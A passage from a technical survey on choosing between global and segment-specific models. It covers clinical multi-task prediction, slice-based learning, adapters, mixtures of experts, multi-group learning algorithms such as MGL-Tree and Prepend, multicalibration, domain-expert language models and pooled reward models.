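The AUC for all patients together is higher than for any cohort because a model can also raise it by ranking patients in the high-risk cohort above those in the others. Suresh and colleagues also trained a separate network for each cohort. These did significantly worse in all cases, and the paper doesn't report their scores.

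The clusters were not clearly better than grouping patients by the care unit where they were first admitted, which the hospital already recorded. With one head for each of the five units, macro AUC rose from 0.842 to 0.857, and AUC for all patients together reached 0.866, higher than with the clusters. Coronary care was the one unit that did not benefit. Its AUC stayed about the same, but at a threshold that caught 80% of deaths, the share of flagged patients who died fell from 24.8% to 22.9%.

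The gain disappeared when Suresh and colleagues used 48 hours of data to predict deaths after 72 hours. The remaining 30,428 patients formed two cohorts. Macro AUC was 0.834 for the global model and 0.833 for the multi-task model. With heads for care units, macro AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.839. Suresh and colleagues suggest that hospitals run fewer routine tests on the second day, which leaves more gaps in the data for the autoencoder, and that the first care unit becomes less informative about patients as their stay goes on.

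Even the gains at 24 hours are less certain than their tiny p-values would indicate, because the significance tests treated 100 resamples of one test set as independent evidence. The test set for the smallest cohort contained only about 21 deaths, so each AUC there has a standard error of more than 0.05. The difference between the two models' AUCs has a smaller standard error because both models scored the same patients, but a difference of 0.018 could still be due to chance.

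### Slice-based learning

Using a separate head for each segment requires knowing each case's segment at prediction time, which may be difficult or impossible. In *Slice-based Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019), developers instead write rough rules that mark important slices of the training data. For a self-driving car, one rule might use pixel brightness to mark night scenes, and another might run a slow bicycle detector to mark scenes with bicycles.

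The network learns to predict from its shared representation which slices an example belongs to. It also learns a small extra representation for each slice, using only that slice's examples. To make a prediction, it combines these representations, giving more weight to slices that the example probably belongs to and to slices whose own predictions are confident. The rules are needed only during training, and slices can overlap.

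The experiments tested models on judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and detecting cyclists in video (CyDet). The table shows overall scores, multiplied by 100. The score for CoLA is a correlation coefficient, and the score for RTE and CyDet is F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | CoLA | RTE | CyDet | Average change on CyDet slices |
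|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network without slices | 57.8 | 67.0 | 39.4 | – |
| One head per slice | 57.4 | 67.9 | 37.4 | −0.7 |
| One network per slice, combined by a gate | 57.2 | 69.2 | Out of memory | – |
| Slice-based learning | 58.3 | 69.5 | 40.9 | +2.3 |

The overall differences were small, and the CyDet scores had standard deviations of about 4 to 5 points between runs. Individual slices changed more. On CoLA, the largest gain on any slice was 19.0 points with slice-based learning and 20.0 with a full network per slice. Slice-based learning added 12% to the number of parameters, while each additional full network added 100%.

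The result was clearer on an artificial dataset in which two small slices followed their own rules. Without slices, F1 was 52.9 on the first slice and 68.8 on the second. Separate heads scored 50.0 and 75.0, slice-based learning scored 91.2 and 81.3, and separate networks scored 88.2 and 87.5. Slice-based learning therefore gave most of the benefit of separate networks while using far fewer resources.

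### Small adapters for each segment

Adapters are small trainable additions to a large network whose original parameters stay fixed. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) replaces a layer's weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many, so it is practical to have a separate adapter for each segment.

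Adapters can also be trained in stages. *PROPER* (2025), a method for personalising language models, first trains an adapter on the whole population and merges it into the network, then adapts the merged network to groups. The group stage therefore has to learn only how each group differs from the population.

*Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a way to handle combinations of attributes by training one adapter for each attribute value, such as an age band, on top of a shared adapter. With five attributes of four values each, this takes 20 adapters instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations, and the developer can assemble a combination that never occurred in training. But adding the adapters works only if the attributes' effects roughly add up, so it could fail for exceptions like the young women in the earlier clinical example.

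In *CuMA* (2026), groups share a pool of adapters instead. The output of a layer for input h is

W_0h + Σ_i g_i B_i A_i h,

where W_0 contains the fixed weights and the mixing weights g_i depend on the person's demographic profile. Groups with similar values can use similar mixtures, while groups with conflicting values can train different adapters. Borrowing from other adapters does not always help, however. In the experiments on combining adapters from different tasks that Bi and colleagues review, several tasks gained, but the improvements were uneven.

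### Gates that learn the segments

In a mixture of experts, the network learns the segments during training. It contains several expert models and a gate that decides how much to use each one:

f(x) = Σ_m π_m(x) f_m(x),

where f_m(x) is the prediction of expert m and π_m(x) is its weight for input x. The weights sum to one. Training adjusts the gate and the experts together, so an expert that does well on certain inputs tends to receive more of them.

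The gate can only use the information in its inputs. In the running example, the features do not reveal the segment, so the best gate would give everyone weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which reproduces the pooled model.

Training can also go wrong when the inputs do reveal the segments. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes two ways. The gate may spread every input over many experts, so that none specialises, or it may send nearly everything to a few experts and leave the others untrained. The remedy adds two penalties to the training loss:

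- −Σ_m π_m(x) log π_m(x), averaged over the inputs, which is high when the gate is undecided about individual inputs
- Σ_m (π̄_m − 1/M)², where π̄_m is expert m's average weight and M is the number of experts, which is high when a few experts do most of the work

The balance penalty can work against small segments. With two experts, a gate that correctly separates a 90/10 population receives a penalty of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while one that sends half of the people to each expert receives none. A developer who expects a small segment should weaken this penalty or replace 1/M with the expected shares.

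Imbalance between groups can also distort the gate by leading it to send them to only a few experts, a problem Hwang (2026) describes as "routing-induced bias" in *Fairness-Aware Mixture-of-Experts via Subgroup Reweighting and Gate Regularization*. Hwang proposes giving small groups more weight in training and regularising the gate's entropy so that routing does not simply follow group attributes. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) takes the opposite approach, using each expert as the predictor for one hidden group. It trains the gate and experts on a loss that combines average and worst-group performance. Whether routing by group is desirable depends on whether the groups need different rules.

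### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

An ensemble can also apply several decision rules to everyone, without routing each person to one of them. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, train a network by ERM, freeze it and replace its last layer with 15 classifiers. Each classifier has one point per class, called a prototype, in the network's representation space. It gives the highest probability to the class whose prototype is nearest to the input's representation. The final prediction is the average of the 15 classifiers' probabilities.

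The classifiers would be of little use if they were all alike, so each trains on a different class-balanced sample of the validation data, with a penalty for prototypes that resemble earlier ones of the same class. On Waterbirds, some landbird prototypes ended up near images of birds on land and others near images of birds over water. Like the methods that retrain a single model, this one can help groups that are not segments.

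To and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy with that of ERM and DFR. None of the methods received group labels for training:

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Diverse prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% |
| MetaShift | 82.1% | 81.4% | 84.1% |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8% | 74.4% | 87.9% |
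| NICO++ | 35.0% | 38.0% | 50.0% |

The average gain over DFR is 7 points. That average includes ImageNetBG and NICO++, image collections that test backgrounds or settings missing from training. Earlier methods had hardly helped on either. But the NICO++ result was exactly 50.0% in every run, which suggests that its worst group has only a handful of test images.

The prototypes helped less when the starting network was stronger. With longer training and more varied images, ERM averaged 67.7% over nine datasets, and the prototypes raised this to 75.6%. On CivilComments, they lowered ERM's score slightly, from 69.4% to 68.9%. The paper also describes tuning by worst-group validation accuracy. If this applied to the experiments meant to run without group labels, they still used group labels for tuning.

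Diversity seems to account for only part of the improvement. Going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy on four datasets by an average of 3.7% in relative terms, or roughly 3 points, and adding more prototypes didn't raise it further. The total improvement over ERM on those datasets was about 11 points, so most of it probably came from retraining on balanced data with a distance-based classifier.

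### When sharing hurts a segment

Negative transfer occurs when sharing makes a segment's predictions worse than its own data alone would. For a weighted average, the condition is exact. Suppose a segment's own model has variance V and the squared distance between its true coefficients and the shared ones is δ². A weight w on its own model gives an excess error of w²V + (1 − w)²δ², which is higher than V when

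δ² > V(1 + w) / (1 − w).

Suppose there are many segments like B with 100 examples each, so that V is 0.253. If their squared distances from the shared model also average 0.253, a hierarchical model will use a weight of about 0.5. Sharing then halves the average error, but it increases the error for any segment whose squared distance is above 0.76. A segment at a squared distance of 2 has an error of 0.56, more than twice what it would have with a separate model. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing how much to share, because it can improve while the most unusual segment gets worse predictions.

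*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) lists three causes of negative transfer in neural networks. Tasks may need different representations, a large task may dominate training, or the tasks may pull the shared parameters in conflicting directions. All three can occur together. In the running example, the gradients for A and B point in opposite directions at the pooled solution. A's gradient is a ninth as long as B's but has nine times the weight, so the two cancel and training stops while B's error is still 0.405.

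One remedy is to share data only among similar segments. The clustered hierarchical model in *Externally Controlled Trials* groups segments by how patients responded, then fits a separate hierarchical model in each cluster. This protects an unusual segment if it gets its own cluster, but when segments are small, the estimated responses are noisy and the segment can end up in the wrong cluster.

Another remedy is to limit the shared model's pull on each segment. Penalizing the squared distance from the shared coefficients pulls harder on segments that are further away, which sharing is most likely to hurt. If the penalty is instead on the distance itself, the pull is equally strong at any distance, so a segment with enough evidence for its own rule can move away from the shared coefficients. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, develop a family of methods that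 shrink each task's estimate towards a shared prototype, adapt to how similar the tasks are, and tolerate a few outlying tasks with contaminated data.

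## Refining a global model only where the data support it

Partial pooling gives every segment a somewhat different model. A more cautious approach keeps the global model unless the evidence for changing it in a segment is strong enough. The developer can then replace the model in that segment or correct its predicted probabilities.

### Multi-group learning

Replacing the model is straightforward when segments do not overlap. But an 85-year-old woman belongs to both "women" and "over eighty", and the best model for women may do badly on people over eighty. Multi-group learning looks for one predictor f that does well in every group at once, even if the groups overlap. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, credit Rothblum and Yona with formalising this goal, which in the notation used so far is

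R_g(f) − min R_g(h) over all h in H ≤ τ_g, for every group g in G.

The left side is f's excess error in group g, measured against the class of models H. G is the list of groups, and τ_g is a tolerance that gets smaller the more training examples the group has. The predictor f may lie outside H, for example by using different models for different people.

In multi-group learning, the developer must list the groups in advance and know at prediction time which of them a person belongs to. Every group is therefore also a segment. This excludes groups such as waterbirds on land, because identifying them requires the label the model is trying to predict.

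### MGL-Tree

MGL-Tree, from Deng and Hsu, works when any two groups are either disjoint or nested, like "over eighty" and "women over eighty". Such groups form a tree, and the algorithm works down it:

1. Put the whole population at the root and each group below the smallest group that contains it.
2. Fit a model to all the data and assign it to the root.
3. Visit the other groups level by level, from coarse to fine.
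4. At each group g, fit a model to g's examples alone. Calculate how much lower its training error on g is than that of the model assigned to g's parent.
5. If the difference is at least a margin ε_n(g), assign the new model to g. Otherwise assign the parent's model.
6. For a new person, use the model assigned to the smallest group that contains them.

Suppose a hospital's global model is wrong for 30% of patients over eighty. The table shows how the algorithm might proceed, with margins that are larger for smaller groups:

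| Group | Patients | Error of parent's model | Error of own model | Gain in points | Margin in points | Model used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over eighty | 1,000 | 30% | 20% | 10 | 6.0 | Own |
| Women over eighty | 600 | 19% | 15% | 4 | 7.7 | Parent's |
| Men over eighty | 400 | 21.5% | 10% | 11.5 | 9.5 | Own |

Men over eighty get their own model, but women over eighty get the model fitted to everyone over eighty, because a gain of 4 points in a group of 600 could easily be due to chance.

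Dividing by age and then sex gives a different tree from dividing by sex and then age. An expert can choose the order of the attributes. In their experiments, Deng and Hsu found similar results for all orders.

### Why there has to be a margin

A model fitted to one group has the lowest training error on that group of any model in its class. Without a required margin of improvement, refinement would therefore give every group its own model.

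The running example shows how misleading the training error can be. With n examples from B, the expected training error of B's own model is 1 − 20/n, while the pooled model's error in B is about 1.405. The apparent gain is the difference between them:

| Examples from B | Apparent gain on training data | True gain on new people | Margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.805 | −0.285 | 1.090 |
| 70 | 0.691 | −0.003 | 0.694 |
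| 100 | 0.605 | 0.152 | 0.453 |
| 500 | 0.445 | 0.363 | 0.082 |

B's own model looks most attractive with 50 examples, when using it would do the most harm. With a fixed margin, a developer could not accept the new model at 100 examples and reject it at 50, because the apparent gain is smaller at 100. The last column shows the apparent gain minus the true gain. This difference falls quickly as n grows, and using it as the margin gives the right decision on average at every sample size. In a single sample the gain also varies by chance, so a cautious developer would use a larger margin.

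### The theoretical margin

For a finite class of models and a loss between 0 and 1, Deng and Hsu set the margin at

ε_n(g) = 18 √[(2 log(|G||H|) + log(8/δ)) / n_g],

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final predictor's excess error is then at most 2ε_n(g) in every group.

The margin is this large because every replacement is meant to be a real improvement. Let u be half the margin. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model's training error in every group is within u of its true error. If the new model's training error is lower by at least 2u, its true error cannot be higher than that of the model it replaces. The replacement therefore can't increase the error in any larger group that contains g. If the gain is below 2u, the algorithm keeps the parent's model, whose excess error is at most 2u plus 2u for sampling error, for a total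 of 4u, or 2ε_n(g).

Take 50 groups, 1,000 candidate models, δ = 0.05 and a group with 10,000 examples. The margin is

18 √[(2 log 50,000 + log 160) / 10,000] = 18 √(26.7 / 10,000) ≈ 0.93.

The group would get its own model only if that model's error rate were 93 percentage points lower. The guarantee limits the excess error to at most 1.86, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. With fewer than about 8,700 examples, the required margin is above 100 points, so no group could get its own model. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 3.5 million examples.

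Deng and Hsu do not report the margin they used in their experiments, but it must have been much smaller than the formula's. On employment data from California, MGL-Tree adopted separate models for two subgroups of a race category with only 3,531 people, where the formula's margin would be above 1. In a poster, Deng and Hsu call the theoretical margin "possibly conservative". A developer can replace the 18 in the formula with a smaller number chosen using the error on held-out data, but then loses the guarantee.

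### Prepend and overlapping groups

When groups overlap without being nested, they do not form a tree. Prepend, which Tosh and Hsu introduced, instead builds a list of rules such as "if the patient is over eighty, use model 2; otherwise, if the patient is a woman, use model 1; otherwise use the global model". The first rule that applies decides the prediction. The algorithm starts with the global model alone and repeats two steps:

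1. Search all groups and models for the pair whose improvement over the current list exceeds the group's margin by the most.
2. If there is such a pair, put it at the front of the list. Otherwise stop.

A new rule for people over eighty also changes the predictions for women over eighty, so it can increase the error for women as a whole. The algorithm may then put another rule for women in front. Hsu (2023) points out in *Algorithms for multi-group learning* that the algorithm can select the same group several times.

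The process still has to end, because each new rule lowers the overall training error by at least the group's share of the data times its margin. If every group has at least 5% of the data and the margin is 10 percentage points, each rule lowers the overall error by at least half a percentage point. Starting from an error of 20%, the process can add at most 40 rules.

Tosh and Hsu prove that the size of each group and the error of each model in each group are not enough to calculate the right order of rules directly, although doing so would be quicker. They construct two populations in which these figures are the same. Whatever list the developer chooses, some group in one of the two populations has an excess error of at least 12.5 points. The right order also depends on what happens where the groups overlap.

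### Comparing the guarantees

Prepend's simplicity comes with a weaker guarantee. For finite G and H, its excess error in group g is at most

22 [log(8|G||H|/δ) / (γn_g)]^(1/3),

where γ is the smallest group's share of the data. A single small group therefore weakens the guarantee for everyone. Adding a group with 1% of the data to a list whose smallest group had 10% makes the bound on every other group more than twice as large.

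Tosh and Hsu also give a randomised method whose bound shrinks with the square root of n_g and does not depend on the smallest group. It pairs every model with every group, and a pair makes predictions only for members of its group. The method goes through the training examples one at a time, gives more weight to pairs that have predicted well, and saves the weights at each step. To make a prediction, it picks a saved set of weights at random and uses those weights to pick a pair. Two identical patients can therefore get different predictions. Deng and Hsu doubt that the method can be implemented in practice, because it has to list every model in the class.

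*Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026), a later version of Prepend, reduces the overfitting that comes from checking the same data repeatedly. It adds random noise to each comparison and to the threshold, so that no single training example has much influence on which groups the algorithm selects. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of limiting what a calculation reveals about any one person.

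Leaving out logarithmic factors, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Groups allowed | Final predictor | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona's original method | Any | Complex combination of models and groups | 256 times as much |
| Prepend | Any | List of rules | 8 times |
| Shaky Prepend | Any | List of rules | 5.7 times |
| Randomised method | Any | Random choice among many predictors | 4 times |
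| MGL-Tree | Nested or disjoint | Tree | 4 times |

MGL-Tree has the best rate and a simple predictor, but it works only for groups that form a tree. For rare groups, the improvement from Shaky Prepend is smaller than it appears in the table. Its bound is proportional to n^(−2/5) divided by the group's share of the data, where n is the total number of examples. For the smallest group, this beats Prepend's bound only when n is above roughly 1/γ⁵, again ignoring constants and logarithms. This threshold is 100,000 examples for a group with 10% of the data and 3.2 million for one with 5%. Larger groups benefit at smaller n because their bounds no longer depend on the smallest group.

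None of these guarantees is informative at ordinary sample sizes. With 50 groups, 1,000 models, δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples in the group and a smallest group with 10% of the data, the bound is about 5.5 for Prepend, 3.3 for the randomised method and 1.86 for MGL-Tree. All three exceed the maximum possible loss of 1, so the choice between methods has to depend on experiments.

If every group has a model in H that makes no mistakes on that group, the developer can use a much simpler method, which is to fit one model to each group and take a majority vote among the models for the groups a person belongs to. Tosh and Hsu prove that the error then falls in proportion to 1/n_g. They also give an example without perfect models in which voting always leaves some group with an excess error above 25 points.

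### Results on census data

Deng and Hsu compared MGL-Tree with Prepend on twelve datasets from the US census. Nine covered California, New York or Florida, and three combined 18 states. The tasks were to predict whether a person was employed, earned over $50,000 or had public health insurance. Deng and Hsu formed between 54 and 450 groups by combining race, sex and age; race, sex and education; state, race and sex; or state, race and age.

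They also tested global ERM and "group ERM", a model trained and tested on one group alone. Each method used logistic regression, decision trees of limited depth, random forests or XGBoost, a program for boosted trees. They measured the error in each group on a held-out 20% of the data and averaged over ten random splits.

MGL-Tree did about as well as or better than both global ERM and group ERM across the datasets, and it matched or beat Prepend in almost every group. Deng and Hsu plot the differences but don't list the numbers. The gains over the two ERM methods were largest for two-level decision trees, smaller for logistic regression and smallest for random forests and XGBoost, which are flexible enough to fit some differences between groups on their own. But a refined simple model can beat a flexible global one. On employment in California, MGL-Tree with logistic regression had a clearly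 lower error than a global random forest in almost all groups.

On some datasets, no method did much better than global ERM. Random forests and XGBoost also had about the same error as simpler models on these datasets, which suggests that most of the remaining error was noise.

Prepend was the method that overfitted California's income data in the earlier comparison, and it uses models for the smallest groups more readily than MGL-Tree does. Dividing California's population by race, sex and age gives 36 groups at the finest level. The table shows how many of them got their own logistic regression:

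| Task | MGL-Tree | Prepend | Which predicted better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 26 of 36 | 36 of 36 | About equal in most groups |
| Income | 10 of 36 | 28 of 36 | MGL-Tree in many groups |

The smallest race category in the income data has 1,585 people, or an average of 264 in each of its six subgroups. Prepend used separate models for five of these subgroups, while MGL-Tree used the global model for all six. Deng and Hsu conclude that Prepend overfitted because it can add groups in any order. MGL-Tree tries the coarse groups first and uses a small group's model only if it beats the best coarser model, which it often doesn't. Prepend also picks the group with the largest apparent gain, which may favour small groups because their training errors are the most misleading.

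### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Some methods keep the global model everywhere and correct its probabilities. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed rates, so that 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk fall ill. A calibrated model can still be wrong about one group if its errors in other groups offset the errors in that group.

Multiaccuracy requires predictions to be right on average in every group. With Y = 1 for people who fall ill, Y = 0 for everyone else, and g(X) = 1 for members of the group and 0 otherwise, the condition is

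|E[(f(X) − Y) g(X)]| ≤ α for every g in G.

The average is over the whole population, so if α is 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population meets the condition however wrong its predictions are. To protect small groups, a developer should divide this average by the group's share of the population or choose a much smaller α.

Multicalibration is stricter than multiaccuracy because it requires the predictions to be calibrated within every group. Suppose half of the patients over eighty get a predicted risk of 10% and half get 50%, but 30% of each half fall ill. The average prediction is right, so the model is multiaccurate for this group, but it isn't multicalibrated.

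*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration and showed that it can be achieved for any collection of large groups. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the description of the groups. The algorithm searches for a group and a range of predictions where the predictions are inaccurate, corrects them there, and repeats.

### A worked correction

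Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of illness, and 200 of them fall ill. The model is calibrated for these patients as a whole, but not by age:

| Patients | Number | Predicted risk | Fell ill | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over eighty | 200 | 20% | 70 | 35% |
| Eighty or younger | 800 | 20% | 130 | 16.25% |

The prediction for patients over eighty is 15 points too low, so the algorithm raises it from 20% to 35%. The mean squared error for this group falls from 0.35 × 0.8² + 0.65 × 0.2² = 0.25 to 0.35 × 0.65² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.2275. The reduction of 0.0225 is the square of the 15-point gap. If the tolerance is 2 points, the algorithm also lowers the prediction for younger patients to 16.25%.

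The next check might find a gap for women. Correcting it would change the predictions for women over eighty, so the algorithm would have to check patients over eighty again. Each correction lowers the mean squared error over the whole population by the share of people affected times the square of the gap. If each correction affects at least 5% of people and closes a gap of at least 5 points, it lowers the error by at least 0.000125. If the error starts at 0.25, the algorithm must stop after at most 2,000 corrections.

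The corrections also have to apply to new patients. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes the usual solution, which is to save the corrections as a list and apply them in the same order to each new prediction.

The data support a correction better when it is based on more people. If the true risk were 20%, the observed rate among 200 patients would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 2.8 points, so an observed rate of 35% is unlikely to be chance. If 7 of only 20 patients had fallen ill, the observed rate would also be 35%, but the standard error would be 8.9 points. Small samples like this are common because, as *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) explains, the algorithms repeatedly divide the predictions into a limited set of values. With ten ranges of predictions and 20 groups, there are 200 combinations to check.

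### Calibration is not accuracy

A multicalibrated model can still have a large excess error in a segment. In the running example, the pooled model's predictions and the outcomes both average zero in B, so the model is already multiaccurate for A and B. Calibrating it within B only rescales its predictions, so it still combines the features mostly according to A's rule. If θ_A and θ_B both have length 1, the scaling factor is about 0.81, and B's excess error falls only from 0.405 to 0.371.

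Finer groups, such as members of B with a high value of one feature, would help because their average outcome can differ from the average prediction. Zhang and colleagues note that multiaccuracy over suitably chosen groups can lead to good multi-group learning. But Tosh and Hsu show that the resulting guarantee is useful only for groups in which some model already has a low error.

### When these corrections help

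Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest test of these methods in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They compared the original algorithm with a newer family of algorithms and with standard methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression, which fits a single rising curve from the model's scores to the observed rates.

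On tabular data, models that were already well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated in each group. The table shows the largest calibration error in any group for four kinds of model on MEPS, a medical survey:

| Model | No correction | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
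| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Neither kind of multicalibration algorithm significantly improved the neural network or logistic regression. Both greatly reduced the error of naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the inputs as independent and often gives extreme probabilities. Isotonic regression achieved most of the same improvement, although it cannot correct two groups with the same score in opposite directions. This is probably because naive Bayes was badly calibrated for everyone, so a single curve could fix most of the problem.

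On MEPS, the original algorithm produced identical results for all six kinds of model that Hansen and colleagues tested. Its best setting probably held back all the training data for the corrections and left none to train the model. If so, these results show how well the algorithm predicts without a trained model, not how well it corrects one. Its accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 86.4% for the uncorrected neural network and 71.4% for uncorrected naive Bayes.

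The gains for well-calibrated models were also at most 0.01 on three of the other tabular datasets. The exception was HMDA, a set of mortgage applications, where the largest group error fell by 0.03 to 0.07. On HMDA, the neural network had the lowest group calibration error when 40% of the training data was used for the corrections, but the highest accuracy when only 10% was. The better-calibrated version was about 2 points less accurate.

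Refinement often requires data held back from training, because a neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, leaving few errors to correct. The amount of held-back data needed can be large. In theory, the original algorithm needs 16 times as much data to halve the allowed calibration error.

Larger models on images and text benefited more. The original algorithm reduced the largest group error in five of six cases. For a vision transformer that detects cancer in tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02 with almost no loss of accuracy. For a network that classifies Amazon reviews, it fell from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression reached only 0.078. But on toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032 and the original algorithm only to 0.043. A developer should try isotonic regression first, since it needs no tuning and takes far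 less computing time, and then check whether any group is still badly calibrated.

Meta has developed a multicalibration method for very large systems, *MCGrad* (2025). On the public Bank Marketing dataset, it lowered all five reported error measures compared with the uncorrected model and more than halved two of them. Hansen and colleagues found that well-calibrated models benefited little from multicalibration on the same dataset, but they measured calibration differently, so the two results are not directly comparable.

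## Language models and reward models split by segment

Developers of language models also have to choose between one model and several. They can train a separate model on each subject, such as law or programming. Because people disagree about what makes a good answer, developers can also model each group's preferences separately. There may be billions of words of training text on a subject but only a few hundred judgments from a group.

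### One expert for each cluster of text

Gururangan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery*, split a collection of documents without using any labels:

1. Represent each document by the words it contains, with more weight on words that are rare elsewhere, and use k-means to form clusters of equal size.
2. Make one copy of an existing language model for each cluster.
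3. Continue training each copy, called an expert, on its own cluster alone.
4. To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), average the experts' predictions, with more weight on experts whose clusters are close to the text so far.

The weight of cluster j is proportional to exp(−d_j² / T), where d_j is the distance from the text to the cluster's centre and T is usually 0.1. With two clusters and T = 0.1, squared distances of 0.5 and 0.6 give weights of 73% and 27%, while squared distances of 0.5 and 0.8 give 95% and 5%.

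Gururangan and colleagues compared k experts, each with 1.3 billion parameters, with a single model trained on the same total number of tokens, so each expert saw only about 1/k of them. On both web pages and academic papers, the experts had lower perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better) than the single model. The best number of clusters grew with the amount of data, from 8 with 21 billion tokens of web text to 16 with 168 billion. With more clusters than that, each expert had too little data, although even 128 clusters did better than one model.

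Experts trained on random clusters did worse than the single model, so the clusters have to differ in content.

Sixteen experts also have 16 times as many parameters as one. Using only the nearest expert makes each prediction cost about the same as with the single model, and perplexity was still lower. Results on six text-classification tasks were less favourable:

| Model | Parameters used per prediction | Average accuracy |
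|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.3 billion | 66.2% |
| 16 experts, nearest one | 1.3 billion | 65.4% |
| 16 experts, nearest four | 5.2 billion | 68.8% |
| 16 experts, all | 20.8 billion | 69.9% |
| One larger model | 6.7 billion | 69.0% |

The nearest expert beat the single model on only two of the six tasks, although Gururangan and colleagues write that it usually does. On these tasks, the benefit came from combining several experts. Training the larger model took at least 3.5 times as much computation as training the experts.

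### Better routing and later splitting

Word counts are a poor guide to the subject of a short prompt. In *No Need to Talk*, Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues (2024) instead pair each expert with a tiny language model, and each text goes to the expert whose tiny model best predicts the first 256 tokens. With the same total training computation, mixtures of 1.3-billion-parameter experts had up to almost 18% lower perplexity than one model of that size. Perplexity was lower in every segment that this routing created. The mixtures still beat the single model when routing used only 32 tokens.

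Experts can also be small adapters on a shared model. Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, trained 100 adapters on clusters of Wikipedia articles and another 100 on clusters of Python code. For each prompt, they merged the parameters of the most relevant adapters, which costs little more than running one model. The table shows perplexity for two base models:

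| Training | Llama, Wikipedia | Llama, code | Qwen, Wikipedia | Qwen, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 7.849 | 2.581 | 7.702 | 2.317 |
| One adapter per prompt | 7.669 | 2.552 | 7.166 | 2.330 |
| Ten merged adapters | 7.510 | 2.492 | 7.080 | 2.287 |

A single adapter was slightly worse than the fine-tuned model for Qwen on code, but merging ten adapters was better than the fine-tuned model in all four cases. A hundred adapters did much better than ten, but a thousand did no better than a hundred. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 49.0%.

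Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, ask how long to train one shared model before splitting it. Each token of shared training can help all K clusters, whereas specialised training helps only one. Splitting therefore becomes worthwhile when a specialised token reduces its own cluster's loss K times as much as a shared token reduces the average loss.

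A formula fitted to many training runs predicts the best time to split. For models with 1.3 billion parameters and a budget of 720 billion tokens, one model was trained on 340 billion tokens and then split into 16 experts, each trained on about 24 billion more. Average accuracy on eight question-answering tests was 1.5% to 2% higher than for one model trained on the whole budget. In smaller runs, splitting from the start was much worse than not splitting at all.

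Seto and colleagues ran a simpler experiment that helps to explain the gain, training a tiny model to memorise two phone books. When the books were identical, continuing to train one model was always better. When the books shared half of their entries or none, and training time was limited, accuracy was highest if shared training took 20% to 40% of the budget. One model was too small to memorise both books. Splitting by subject probably helps large models for a similar reason. It adds capacity without increasing the computation needed for each prediction, so it can help even when the subjects don't follow conflicting rules.

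Sending a whole prompt to one expert can fail when the prompt covers two subjects. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026), a classifier picked the right subject for 99.7% of prompts, and using one expert per prompt worked slightly better than choosing an expert for each token. But on prompts that combined mathematics with a yes-or-no question, using one expert did better on the mathematics and considerably worse on the question than choosing by token. In *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026), training experts only on their own subject severely reduced their other abilities, while mixing in general data preserved those abilities with little loss in the subject.

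### How one reward model serves the majority

Texts usually reveal their subject, but a prompt often does not reveal what kind of answer its writer would prefer. Developers learn about preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better. A reward model then learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B is

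1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to give answers with high scores.

Suppose 90% of raters always prefer A and 10% always prefer B. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns r(A) − r(B) = log(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2. It correctly predicts that 90% of choices will be A, but no individual rater chooses A 90% of the time. *PEBS* (2026) likewise notes that pooling raters produces a model of an average rater who does not exist.

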